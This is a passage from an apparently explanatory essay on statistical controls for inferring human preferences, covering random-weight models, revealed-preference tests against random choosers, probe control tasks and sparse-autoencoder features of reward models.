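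One could test this by measuring how often each executor agrees with the same model run without principles. If refinement raised the majority vote's agreement with the unaided model as much as its agreement with the judge, the second explanation would be more plausible. The published tables include no run without principles, so they also can't show whether the constitution helped either executor.

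### The same model twice

If the meaning of a principle is in its text, different models should apply it the same way. Clifford and colleagues took ten original principles from each of the six models and had all six models vote on them. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought it did, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables show that this figure belongs to the refined ones.)

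No model agrees with itself 100% of the time, so 72.2% agreement is less poor than it looks. When the same model voted twice on the same principles, its votes matched 80.5% of the time. The temperature was zero, which should make a model choose its most likely answer every time, but small computational differences can still change the output.

The repeat run is the proper baseline because it contains every source of disagreement except the change of model. Two runs of one model disagree on 19.5% of votes, and two different models disagree on 27.8%, so changing the model accounts for about eight points. If chance agreement is 50%, the agreement beyond chance between different models is 73% of that between two runs of the same model.

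The eight points are also an average over very different models. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on 66% of votes, while the other five agreed among themselves on 75%. A model that votes erratically will disagree with its own repeat runs as well as with other models, so each pair of models should ideally have its own baseline from repeat runs of both.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on a grading scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, but left the criteria alone. After the scores are converted back, a judge should give the same grades as before. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. On a repeat run with the scale unchanged, Gemma-4-31B reproduced 97.7% of its grades and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. The reversal therefore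 lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma-4-31B and about four for GPT-5.4. Without the repeat run as a baseline, the two models would have seemed about equally sensitive to the numbering.

Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks and found some loss beyond the repeat run in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Agreement on the repeat runs ranged from 64% to 98%, again at a temperature of zero.

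The comparison between executors lacks this baseline, because Clifford and colleagues report how often a model repeats its principle votes but not how often the judge repeats its final verdicts. If the judge would repeat 95% of them, then most of its disagreement with the majority vote reflects a real difference in how the two combine principles. If it would repeat only 80%, much of that disagreement could be noise. A second run of the judge would measure this rate and cost about as much as the first.

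### Reading importance into weights

An executor could give each principle a weight fitted to the human labels instead of counting votes equally. These weights may not be a reliable ranking of what people care about. If thoroughness received twice the weight of tone, it would not necessarily follow that raters value it twice as much. Psychologists had problems with this kind of inference in the 1970s.

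They had been studying how well experts predict outcomes such as students' grades or psychiatric diagnoses from a set of numerical scores. Researchers commonly fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the expert's own predictions, then used that sum in place of the expert. The sum usually predicted the real outcome better than the expert did. The accepted explanation was that the sum captured the expert's underlying policy without the expert's inconsistency.

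That explanation lacked a null baseline, and Dawes and Corrigan supplied one in 1974. They kept the same scores and made sure that each counted in the right direction, so that higher test results always raised the predicted grade. They then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per study. The psychologist Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, summarises the results as correlations with the true outcome:

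| Outcome predicted | Experts or students | Model of their predictions | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

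On average, random weights did about as well as weights taken from the experts, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes had earlier given a talk called *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, subtitled "the superiority of random linear models to real judges". The experts' knowledge was still useful for choosing which scores to look at and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but the weights added little.

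The reason is that very different weights often give almost the same predictions, which is called a flat maximum. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated variables, $X$ and $Y$. The sums $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ give the larger weight to different variables, yet their correlation is 0.80. If the variables follow a normal distribution and represent differences between two responses, the same response will score higher under both weightings in about 80% of pairs.

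For recovered principles, the same control needs no further model calls. Let $v_{ij}$ be +1 if principle $j$ votes for the first response in pair $i$, −1 if it votes for the second, and 0 if it doesn't apply. A random-weight executor chooses the first response when

$$\sum_j |g_j|\,v_{ij} > 0, \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

and the second when the sum is negative. Drawing the $g_j$ 10,000 times gives a range of accuracies on unseen pairs. If the fitted weights fall in the middle of that range, their sizes tell us nothing reliable about the raters' priorities, even if the constitution as a whole predicts well. Randomising the signs as well would bring the average accuracy down to 50% on shuffled pairs, so the gap between the two controls shows how much the directions contribute.

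Dawes notes that the flat maximum holds generally when the predictors aren't negatively correlated, but preference principles often are, since a more thorough response is usually less concise. If the two variables in the example had a correlation of −0.8, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ would be uncorrelated and would choose the same response only half the time. Fitting weights is therefore most useful when principles conflict. A dataset in which thorough responses were nearly always long could show whether raters accept the length for the sake of the detail. But the relative weights of two principles that usually favour the same response would be close to arbitrary.

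## Whether random choices would also look like preferences

Fitting weights to someone's choices assumes that the choices follow some utility function. Economists can test that assumption without guessing the function's form, using an approach called revealed preference. They only need to know what the person chose and what else the person could have afforded.

Suppose a shopper has 6 euros to spend on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 1 euro a kilo and pears cost 2, and she buys 1 kilo of apples and 2.5 kilos of pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 2.5 kilos of apples and 1 kilo of pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 4.50 euros on Monday, so she turned it down when she could have bought it and had money left over. On Tuesday she turned down Monday's basket, which would also have cost 4.50 euros. If more fruit is always better than less, no single utility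 function can account for both choices.

Contradictions can also run through a chain of choices, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, excludes all of these. A basket is revealed preferred to every basket the person could have afforded instead, and to every basket that a chain of such comparisons leads to. If $x^i$ is the basket bought at prices $p^i$, and $R$ means "is revealed preferred to", the axiom is

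$$x^i \, R \, x^j \;\Rightarrow\; p^j \cdot x^j \le p^j \cdot x^i.$$

If someone's choices rank basket $i$ above basket $j$, then $i$ can't have cost less than $j$ when she bought $j$.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every one of those choices maximises. If the choices violate GARP, no utility function that always values more over less fits them. The theorem doesn't require the person to have had such a function in mind, and many different functions usually fit equally well.

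### Most random shoppers pass

Now replace the shopper with someone who spends the whole 6 euros each day but picks a point on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely. On Monday this random shopper buys between 0 and 3 kilos of pears. Monday's basket would have been affordable on Tuesday only if it contains at least 2 kilos of pears, which is the top third of that range. By symmetry, Tuesday's basket falls within Monday's budget with probability 1/3 too. A contradiction requires both, so its probability is

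$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

Eight in nine random shoppers therefore look perfectly rational, so even if everyone in the experiment passed, that would be poor evidence that anyone had preferences about fruit. The test has low power, which here means a low probability that a random chooser fails it.

More choices make the test better at detecting random behavior. Over ten separate pairs of this kind, judged pair by pair, the share of random shoppers who never contradict themselves falls to $(8/9)^{10}$, or 31%. If all ten pairs use the same two price lists and the researcher compares all twenty baskets with one another, the share falls to 3.4%, because a random shopper then escapes detection only by avoiding the risky third every time on at least one of the two lists. This comparison assumes that the shopper's tastes stay the same throughout. A calculation from separate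 pairs misses contradictions between pairs, so it gives only a lower bound on power, and *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) uses it that way.

But extra choices are useless if the budget lines don't cross. If prices stay the same and the shopper's budget rises from 6 to 12 euros, every basket on the old line is still affordable and no basket on the new line was affordable before, so no pair of choices can conflict. Household spending data often look like this, because incomes grow and relative prices change slowly.

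Preference pairs can have the same weakness. If every response appears in only one pair, the labels cannot contradict one another, and some utility function will fit them even if they came from coin tosses. Pairs built from a rater's ranking of several responses can't form a cycle either, because the ranking already orders them. The test could be given some power by having a rater judge every possible pair from a small set of responses. With three responses, 75% of random raters would still be consistent, but with five, which takes ten judgments, only about 12% would be.

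### Becker, Bronars and Selten

People buy less of a good when its price rises, and economists had seen this as a sign that people maximise utility. In 1962, Gary Becker argued that essentially random behaviour would produce the same pattern, because a price rise changes what people can afford. The random fruit shopper, for example, buys 3 kilos of apples on average when they cost 1 euro, and 1.5 kilos when they cost 2. An analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that she is sensitive to prices, even though she pays no attention to them. *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) calls Becker's model of random behaviour the most prominently cited of its kind.

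Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned Becker's random chooser into a baseline for revealed preference tests. His method simulates a large number of people who choose at random from each budget the real participants faced. The power of the test is the share of these simulated people who violate GARP. Power depends heavily on the budgets, so researchers must compute it separately for each experiment.

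Consistent choices are weaker evidence of rationality when random choices would often look consistent too. In an experiment published by James Cox in 1997, psychiatric hospital patients spent a local currency at the hospital's store, and nearly all of them chose consistently. But there were only seven budgets, and *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) gives the test's power as 0.49, which means that about half of random choosers would also have passed.

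Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, from 1991, combines the two figures in one:

$$m = r - a,$$

where $r$ is the share of people who pass and $a$ is the share of all possible outcomes that would pass. If every point on a budget line counts equally, $a$ is simply the pass rate of Bronars's random choosers. A theory that allows everything has $r = a = 1$ and scores zero, however well it fits. In the two-day fruit test, even a perfect pass rate would earn only 1/9. A negative score means that people do worse than random choosers.

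Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied the measure to the purchases of a large, representative panel of Spanish consumers. They argued that when data satisfy GARP, one can't tell whether economic theory has succeeded or whether its conditions are so weak that "almost anything goes". They found that subtracting $a$ can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

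### People and simulated choosers compared

Andreoni and Miller used GARP to test whether generosity follows consistent preferences. They had 176 economics students make a series of decisions about how to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. A token's value depended on who got it. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on. These values varied between decisions, which changed the price of giving, so a student's choices could contradict one another just as purchases of fruit can. Most students made eight decisions, and those in a final session made eleven.

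Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the revealed preference axioms, and for 14 of those 18 an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the contradiction. Of 50,000 simulated students choosing at random, 78.1% violated the axioms with eight budgets and 94.7% with eleven. The difference is strong evidence that the real students weren't choosing at random.

The pass rate was slightly lower in the session with eleven budgets, at roughly 86% against 91%. But predictive success was higher there, at about 0.8 compared with 0.69, because random choosers passed much less often. Without a baseline, the lower pass rate would look like a worse result for the theory.

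With many budgets, it becomes very hard to avoid violating GARP at least once. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues had 1,182 Dutch adults make 25 decisions each. In each decision, they divided points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange, knowing that a computer would pick one account at random and pay out only what was in it. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP, but so did 77% of the real participants, many of them only slightly.

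Choi and colleagues therefore mainly use Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly someone fails. It is the largest fraction of each budget that one can count as available without a contradiction. The fruit shopper scores 0.75, because each rejected basket would have cost 4.50 out of 6 euros, and the contradiction goes away once the budgets shrink below 4.50. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

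The real participants averaged 0.881 and the random choosers 0.659. More than half the participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the random choosers. So if scores above 0.925 count as a pass, predictive success is over 0.45, but only 0.23 under the strict test. But one participant in ten scored no more than 0.68, hardly better than the average random chooser.

Tolerating small violations makes the test easier for random choosers too. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, re-examined the giving experiment and found that 75% of random choosers violated GARP when no tolerance was allowed, slightly below the original estimate for eight budgets. Only 59% scored below 0.95, a common threshold for tolerating small violations. A study must therefore apply the same tolerance to simulated choosers as to its participants.

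### Is uniform random choice too easy to beat?

Nobody seriously believes that people pick uniformly along a budget line, so rejecting that idea may not teach us much. Bronars also considered two other random choosers. One draws its spending shares in a way that favours an even split, and the other scatters its choices around real people's average shares. In the giving experiment, 75% of uniform choosers violated GARP, compared with 59% of those favouring an even split and 44% of those scattered around average shares. Since 91% of the students passed, subtracting each random chooser's pass rate gives the same student choices a predictive success of 0.66, 0.50 or 0.35.

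Andreoni and colleagues also object that uniform choosers may contradict themselves through choices that real people never make. In the fruit example, suppose that everyone buys mostly whichever fruit is cheaper. They never choose baskets in the risky thirds, so they pass the test whether or not they have stable tastes, yet the simulated power is the same.

Random choosers can instead be built from real choices. Andreoni and Miller created 50,000 artificial students. For each budget, they separately drew an artificial student's choice from those real students had made on that budget. Each choice was therefore one a real student had made, but an artificial student's choices together did not reflect any one person's tastes.

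Suppose one shopper prefers pears and buys 1 kilo of apples and 2.5 of pears on Monday, then 1 of apples and 4 of pears on Tuesday. Another prefers apples and buys 4 of apples and 1 of pears on Monday, then 2.5 of apples and 1 of pears on Tuesday. Both are consistent. An artificial shopper who copies the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday makes the contradictory purchases from the start of this section, and that happens a quarter of the time. If both shoppers had instead bought mostly the cheaper fruit each day, no mixture of their baskets would conflict, and the resampled power would be zero. Resampling can therefore give more or less power than the 1/9 from uniform choice.

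In the giving experiment, it made only a modest difference.

| Budgets | Students who broke an axiom | Uniform random choosers | Resampled choosers | Predictive success, uniform | Predictive success, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 of about 140 | 78.1% | 76.4% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 5 of about 35 | 94.7% | 85.7% | about 0.8 | about 0.7 |

So the students' consistency wasn't just a by-product of where their choices tended to fall. But resampling works less well when people differ a lot. It readily combines one decision from a student who keeps everything with another from a student who shares equally, which creates an artificial person more erratic than any real one. To limit this, Andreoni and colleagues propose drawing mostly from people who made similar choices on the other budgets. The analyst then has to decide how similar those people must be, and no setting is clearly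 best. If the matching is very strict, the artificial people become copies of the real ones and violate GARP only as often as the participants do.

Other researchers make the rival only partly random. Hjertstrand (2021), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, simulates people who allocate just a fraction of their spending at random, and traces how power changes with that fraction. Choi and colleagues simulate people who do have a utility function $U$ but make mistakes, with costly mistakes less likely than cheap ones. The probability density of choosing a basket $x$ is proportional to

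$$e^{\gamma U(x)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches perfect maximisation. Comparing people's choices with those expected at a range of $\gamma$ values is more informative than testing whether they beat chance, because it gives some idea of how large their errors are.

*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) compares a person's choices with random reorderings of those same choices, so it needs no data from other people. It keeps the person's budgets fixed and shuffles the proportions in which they bought the goods from budget to budget, which is similar to the scrambled-label control. In the paper's worked example, someone makes nine choices and scores 0.984, which technically fails GARP. Only 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orderings of those choices score as high, so the person is still clearly more consistent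 than a random reordering would be.

The method cannot distinguish people whose proportions never change from random choosers, because shuffling identical proportions changes nothing. In the giving experiment, this applies to the 40 students who kept everything for themselves and the 25 who always equalised the payoffs, even though they followed the clearest principles in the study. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge the problem for people who always consume goods in fixed proportions, and exclude such preferences by assumption.

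They also describe a household in which Ann and Bob take turns at random to do the shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob always buys two units of milk for each unit of cereal. By their definition the household chooses at random, although both members have firm tastes. A preference dataset that pools labels from many raters could look random for the same reason.

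### What a pass leaves open

Consistency scores seem to measure something lasting about a person. In the Dutch study, people whose consistency was one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15 to 19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. That difference would be hard to explain if the scores were just noise from an unfamiliar computer task.

Still, a perfectly consistent person can choose badly. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account maximises a simple utility function, the number of blue points, and scores 1. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the red account could hold more points, putting everything there would give the same chance of a larger prize. Twenty-nine of the 1,182 participants did almost exactly this, always or nearly always choosing the same end of the line.

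To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues add a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and compute the score again. The average score drops from 0.881 to 0.733. The new test is stricter because it adds a judgment that people ought not to care about the colour of an account. That judgment is surely right in this experiment, but it wasn't inferred from their choices.

Choi and colleagues also point out that people may follow a simple rule because the decision is too complicated for them. The rule can make their choices consistent without reflecting what they want. For example, a rater who compares two long answers by counting the headings would produce very consistent labels.

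*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a general version of this problem. It splits an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. We observe only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour. The shopper who always buys mostly pears might like pears and choose well. She might dislike them and reliably choose the worst basket she can afford, since maximising a utility function and minimising its negative give identical choices. Or she might want nothing in particular and buy pears out of habit. Observing more shopping trips wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict every purchase equally well.

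Inconsistent choices aren't conclusive either. The shopper who contradicted herself between Monday and Tuesday could be making mistakes, or she could prefer pears on Mondays and apples on Tuesdays. Her choices count as irrational under GARP only because the test assumes that her tastes stayed the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they are simple too. Once an agent's behaviour has been described, it takes only a few more words to say that the agent wants to do exactly that, or that it wants nothing. A realistic account may well be longer, because it has to describe both a person's values and the particular ways that person falls short of them. To separate preferences from errors, one needs assumptions about how people go wrong, which can't be derived from behaviour alone. The rule that an account's colour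 shouldn't matter is a small assumption of this kind.

This problem goes beyond the difficulty of inferring causes from predictions, because it would remain even if we could predict every choice a person makes. Raters who pick longer answers may want the detail, or they may want accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. The rule "Select the longer response" predicts both groups' choices equally well, but a developer would want to give the first group longer answers and the second group accurate ones, whatever their length.

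## Controls for preferences encoded in a model's internal numbers

A recovered preference can be stored as numbers instead of written as a sentence. AI developers usually store human preferences in a reward model, a network trained on preference pairs to score responses. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$. A reward model often predicts choices better than a short list of rules does, but its scores don't show the reasons for those choices. Researchers look for reasons in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as politeness, from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder can split the same numbers into features, as it does for the difference between two responses.

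Luck and selection affect these methods as they affect written principles. Probes have a further problem because they are themselves trained. An accurate probe may be detecting the property in the network, or it may have learned to compute the property from simpler information.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control to tell these apart. They studied whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, encode parts of speech.

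1. Train a probe on the real task, which is to give every word in a collection of sentences one of 45 part-of-speech labels.
2. Assign each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, keeping the labels about as common as in the real data.
3. Relabel the sentences so that every occurrence of a word gets that word's random label. "Dog" might become an adverb everywhere.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the random labels and score it on held-out sentences.
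5. Subtract:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Each word has to keep the same random label wherever it appears. If each occurrence of "dog" got its own random label, nothing the probe learned would carry over to new sentences, and every probe would score at chance. With consistent labels, a probe can score well by recognising each word and memorising its label, so the control measures how well it can do that.

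A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with real accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't improve selectivity.

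The same control can be applied to moral judgements. Suppose a researcher collects 50 sentences about each of 40 actions, such as returning a lost wallet or reading someone's diary. People have marked each action as acceptable or not. The researcher trains two probes on 40 of the sentences about each action and tests them on the other ten. For the control, a coin toss decides the label of each action. The results might be:

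| Probe | Real labels | Random labels, one per action | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 96% | 93% | 3 points |
| Linear | 94% | 68% | 26 points |

The large probe can learn almost any 40 verdicts, including meaningless ones. Its 96% score shows that the activations identify the action, but doesn't show that they represent whether the action is acceptable. A stricter test would use actions that were not in the probe's training data. No probe could then predict the random labels better than chance, and one that still scored 85% on the real labels would have found something that acceptable actions share.

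That shared property could still be something other than acceptability, such as pleasant wording, because random labels remove every regularity in the real ones, including any the researcher isn't interested in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

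Other researchers have criticised the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same random label every time, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the control, which would have made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The network's activations may already make each word easy to identify, in which case the control score partly reflects the network.

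These objections limit what one can conclude from selectivity, but a probe that does equally well on both tasks still fails the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A complicated probe, or one that needs many examples, takes more bits. Like usable information, this measures how easy a property is to extract as well as whether it can be extracted.

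Control tasks remain in use, and the best recent examples match the control to the shortcut a probe could use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to parts of speech. The problem is different in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when researchers patch it into the model's computation. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning.

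One control in the paper gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In preference data, a probe might rely on which model wrote each response. Shuffling labels only among pairs written by the same two models would test whether the probe detects anything beyond authorship.

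### Untrained networks

Another baseline is an untrained network with random weights. If a probe does as well on it as on the trained network, the property was already available in the input, not learned in training. Hewitt and Liang ran their linear probe on two layers of ELMo and on an untrained layer placed over ELMo's ordinary word representations.

| Source of the activations | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity (points) |
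|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Accuracy alone may understate what training taught the second layer about parts of speech. The layer scored 96.6%, only 0.3 points above the untrained baseline, but the control scores show that individual words are harder to identify in it. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must be relying on something else, probably information from the surrounding sentence. Training had a clear benefit on a harder task, predicting which word another word depends on grammatically, where the untrained layer scored 79.9% and ELMo's first layer scored 89.7%.

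For human preferences, the model before preference training is often a more useful baseline than one with random weights. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes to estimate, from a fine-tuned model's activations, the feedback an output would have received, and compares the estimates with the true feedback. A close match could come from preference training or from what the model had already learned about good answers. Running the same probe on the model before fine-tuning would separate these two explanations.

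Sparse autoencoders need similar comparisons because a list of named features can easily seem convincing. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers on a test of truthfulness. Four of the top ten concern the correctness of statements, which the paper takes as a sign that the model has developed an internal mechanism for judging correctness. The list also includes features for joking and for concluding statements. Interpreting the four out of ten requires knowing how many of the top ten would look relevant if the labels were shuffled. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to name the features of a reward model and sorts them by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. A few appealing examples chosen from tens of thousands of features can't show how common meaningful features are.

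### How *What's In My Human Feedback?* tests its features

Movva and colleagues' method has more safeguards than most. It first converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then subtracts one embedding from the other for every pair. The sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active on a typical pair. Each feature has a sign. For the basil pair, a numbered-list feature would be negative because the second response contains the lists.

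GPT-5 then proposes five names for each feature, each after reading a different set of five pairs in which the feature is strong. For each name, a smaller model goes through 300 held-out pairs and picks the response in each pair that fits the name better. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these picks and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues keep the name with the highest fidelity, and discard the feature if the correlation isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

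This tests whether a name describes its feature, but it is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The correction for testing 32 features also doesn't account for choosing each name from five candidates. Accounting for that would raise the threshold to about 0.21. The average fidelity was 0.33, so many names are only rough descriptions. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and advise looking at the underlying pairs.

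Movva and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder was needed. They replaced it with two simpler ways of getting 32 features from the same embeddings, then ran the same naming and testing steps. An average of 19.6 autoencoder features passed the fidelity test, compared with 12.7 for the embedding dimensions that varied most and 4.9 for principal components, a standard statistical summary. The comparison shows that more than a third of the selected raw embedding dimensions also get a passable name, which testing the autoencoder alone wouldn't have revealed.

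Human labels are used only in the last step, the regression that holds length constant. A scrambled-label control would therefore take unusually little compute. One would keep the features and their names, shuffle the labels, and refit the regressions, with no further calls to a language model.

The features predict choices better on some datasets than on others. The researchers measure this with AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. They estimate the best achievable score by fine-tuning a reward model on the same data.

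| Dataset | Named features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. On HH-RLHF, most of what the reward model can predict is missing from the features, and much of it is already missing from the embeddings. Describing that dataset's preferences by its named features would therefore leave out a lot.

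A comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI tested each method's ten strongest features for each of five datasets. Of the 50 features per method, 43 from the autoencoder and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted the labels. If all 32 autoencoder features were unrelated to the labels, about 1.6 per dataset would still pass at the 5% level by chance, and choosing the strongest ten on the same pairs used for testing would include them. Chance would therefore produce about eight passes out of 50, so 43 is still a strong result.

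Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the features and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. They gave 282 ratings, exactly two per feature from each person, which leaves none for decoys. Like Forer's students, they had nothing to compare the descriptions with.

Even an accurate name can mislead about what people value. In the Community Alignment data, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability win 34 percentage points less often. The raters were probably objecting to irrelevance rather than to environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Three quarters of the raters also described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

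### Reading a value out and changing it

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use when grading. For example, a model's activations might record how many headings a response has because this helps the model predict the next line, even if the headings don't affect the grade it gives. A probe would find the number of headings either way. To learn whether the grade depends on that number, one has to change the activations that record it and see whether the grade changes.

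Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, did both for essay grading. They had 25 language models grade 75 responses to an English test for college students in Taiwan. The test has a short-answer task, an email task and a full essay. All the models were base models, without further training to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained probes to predict the human score from the activations at each layer of each model. They held out one response at a time and compared the results with 1,000 runs on shuffled scores. They reported the best of each model's 16 to 42 layers, so they corrected for the number of layers. The probes did better than the shuffled runs in all 25 models for the full essays, in 22 for the emails and in nine for the short answers. For the full essays, the best layer explained an average of 77% of the variation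 in human scores.

That result needs another control, because a probe that detected only essay length could also beat the shuffled runs. Predicting the scores from word counts alone would show how much of the 77% could be due to length.

The test's official rubrics also cover separate qualities, such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. To find a direction in the activations for each quality, the researchers had a language model damage good responses in one respect at a time. The direction for grammar, for example, is the average activation on the original responses minus the average on those with damaged grammar. Two trained graders, working independently, correctly identified the damaged quality in all 104 cases. The directions were partly distinct for the two longer tasks, but in the short answers, those for grammar and spelling were statistically indistinguishable.

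To test whether a direction affects the grade, the researchers added it to the activations at one layer while the model graded a damaged response:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, d.$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $n$ is the typical size of activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the model graded grammar separately, pushing along the grammar direction should restore the grade of a response with damaged grammar more than pushing along the other directions.

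Adding the matching direction raised the grade for five of the six qualities, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. Adding directions for the wrong quality raised it almost as much. The matching direction's average advantage was 0.0074 points, less than 2% of its effect. In one comparison, the spelling direction raised the grades of responses with damaged vocabulary more than the vocabulary direction did. Without the wrong-quality control, the test would have looked like successful evidence of separate grading criteria. Instead, the models seem to have had one general mechanism for setting the grade, which several directions could affect.

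The direction that best predicted the human score affected the grade less than the rubric directions did, raising it by 0.13 points on average. This suggests that these models don't mainly rely on the information most useful for predicting human scores when they grade. The predictive signal also usually faded before the last layer, by a median of 34% from its peak.

The study may understate how separate the qualities are. Each direction came from only five to twelve pairs of responses, and in the most reliably measured quarter of cases the matching direction did somewhat better, at 0.67 points against 0.61. The base models were also mediocre graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their scores and the human ones, though the seven best models showed the same lack of separate control. Human graders, too, often let an overall impression influence their marks for individual qualities,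 and Huang and colleagues had no separate human marks to check whether the models were reproducing this habit.

A judge's separate scores on different criteria may not reflect separate principles. A probe might find one direction for honesty and another for tone, yet both could affect the judge's verdict through the same general impression of quality. Testing a direction therefore requires shifting the judge's internal numbers by the same amount along mismatched and random directions and comparing the effects.

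### When random rewards improve a model

Training provides another test, because training a model on a real preference, or correcting that preference in the data, should change the model in the expected way. Movva and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, where raters tended to reject refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores barely changed. Guessing would score 25%, so noise in the labels could explain a rise to that level but not to 46.2%.

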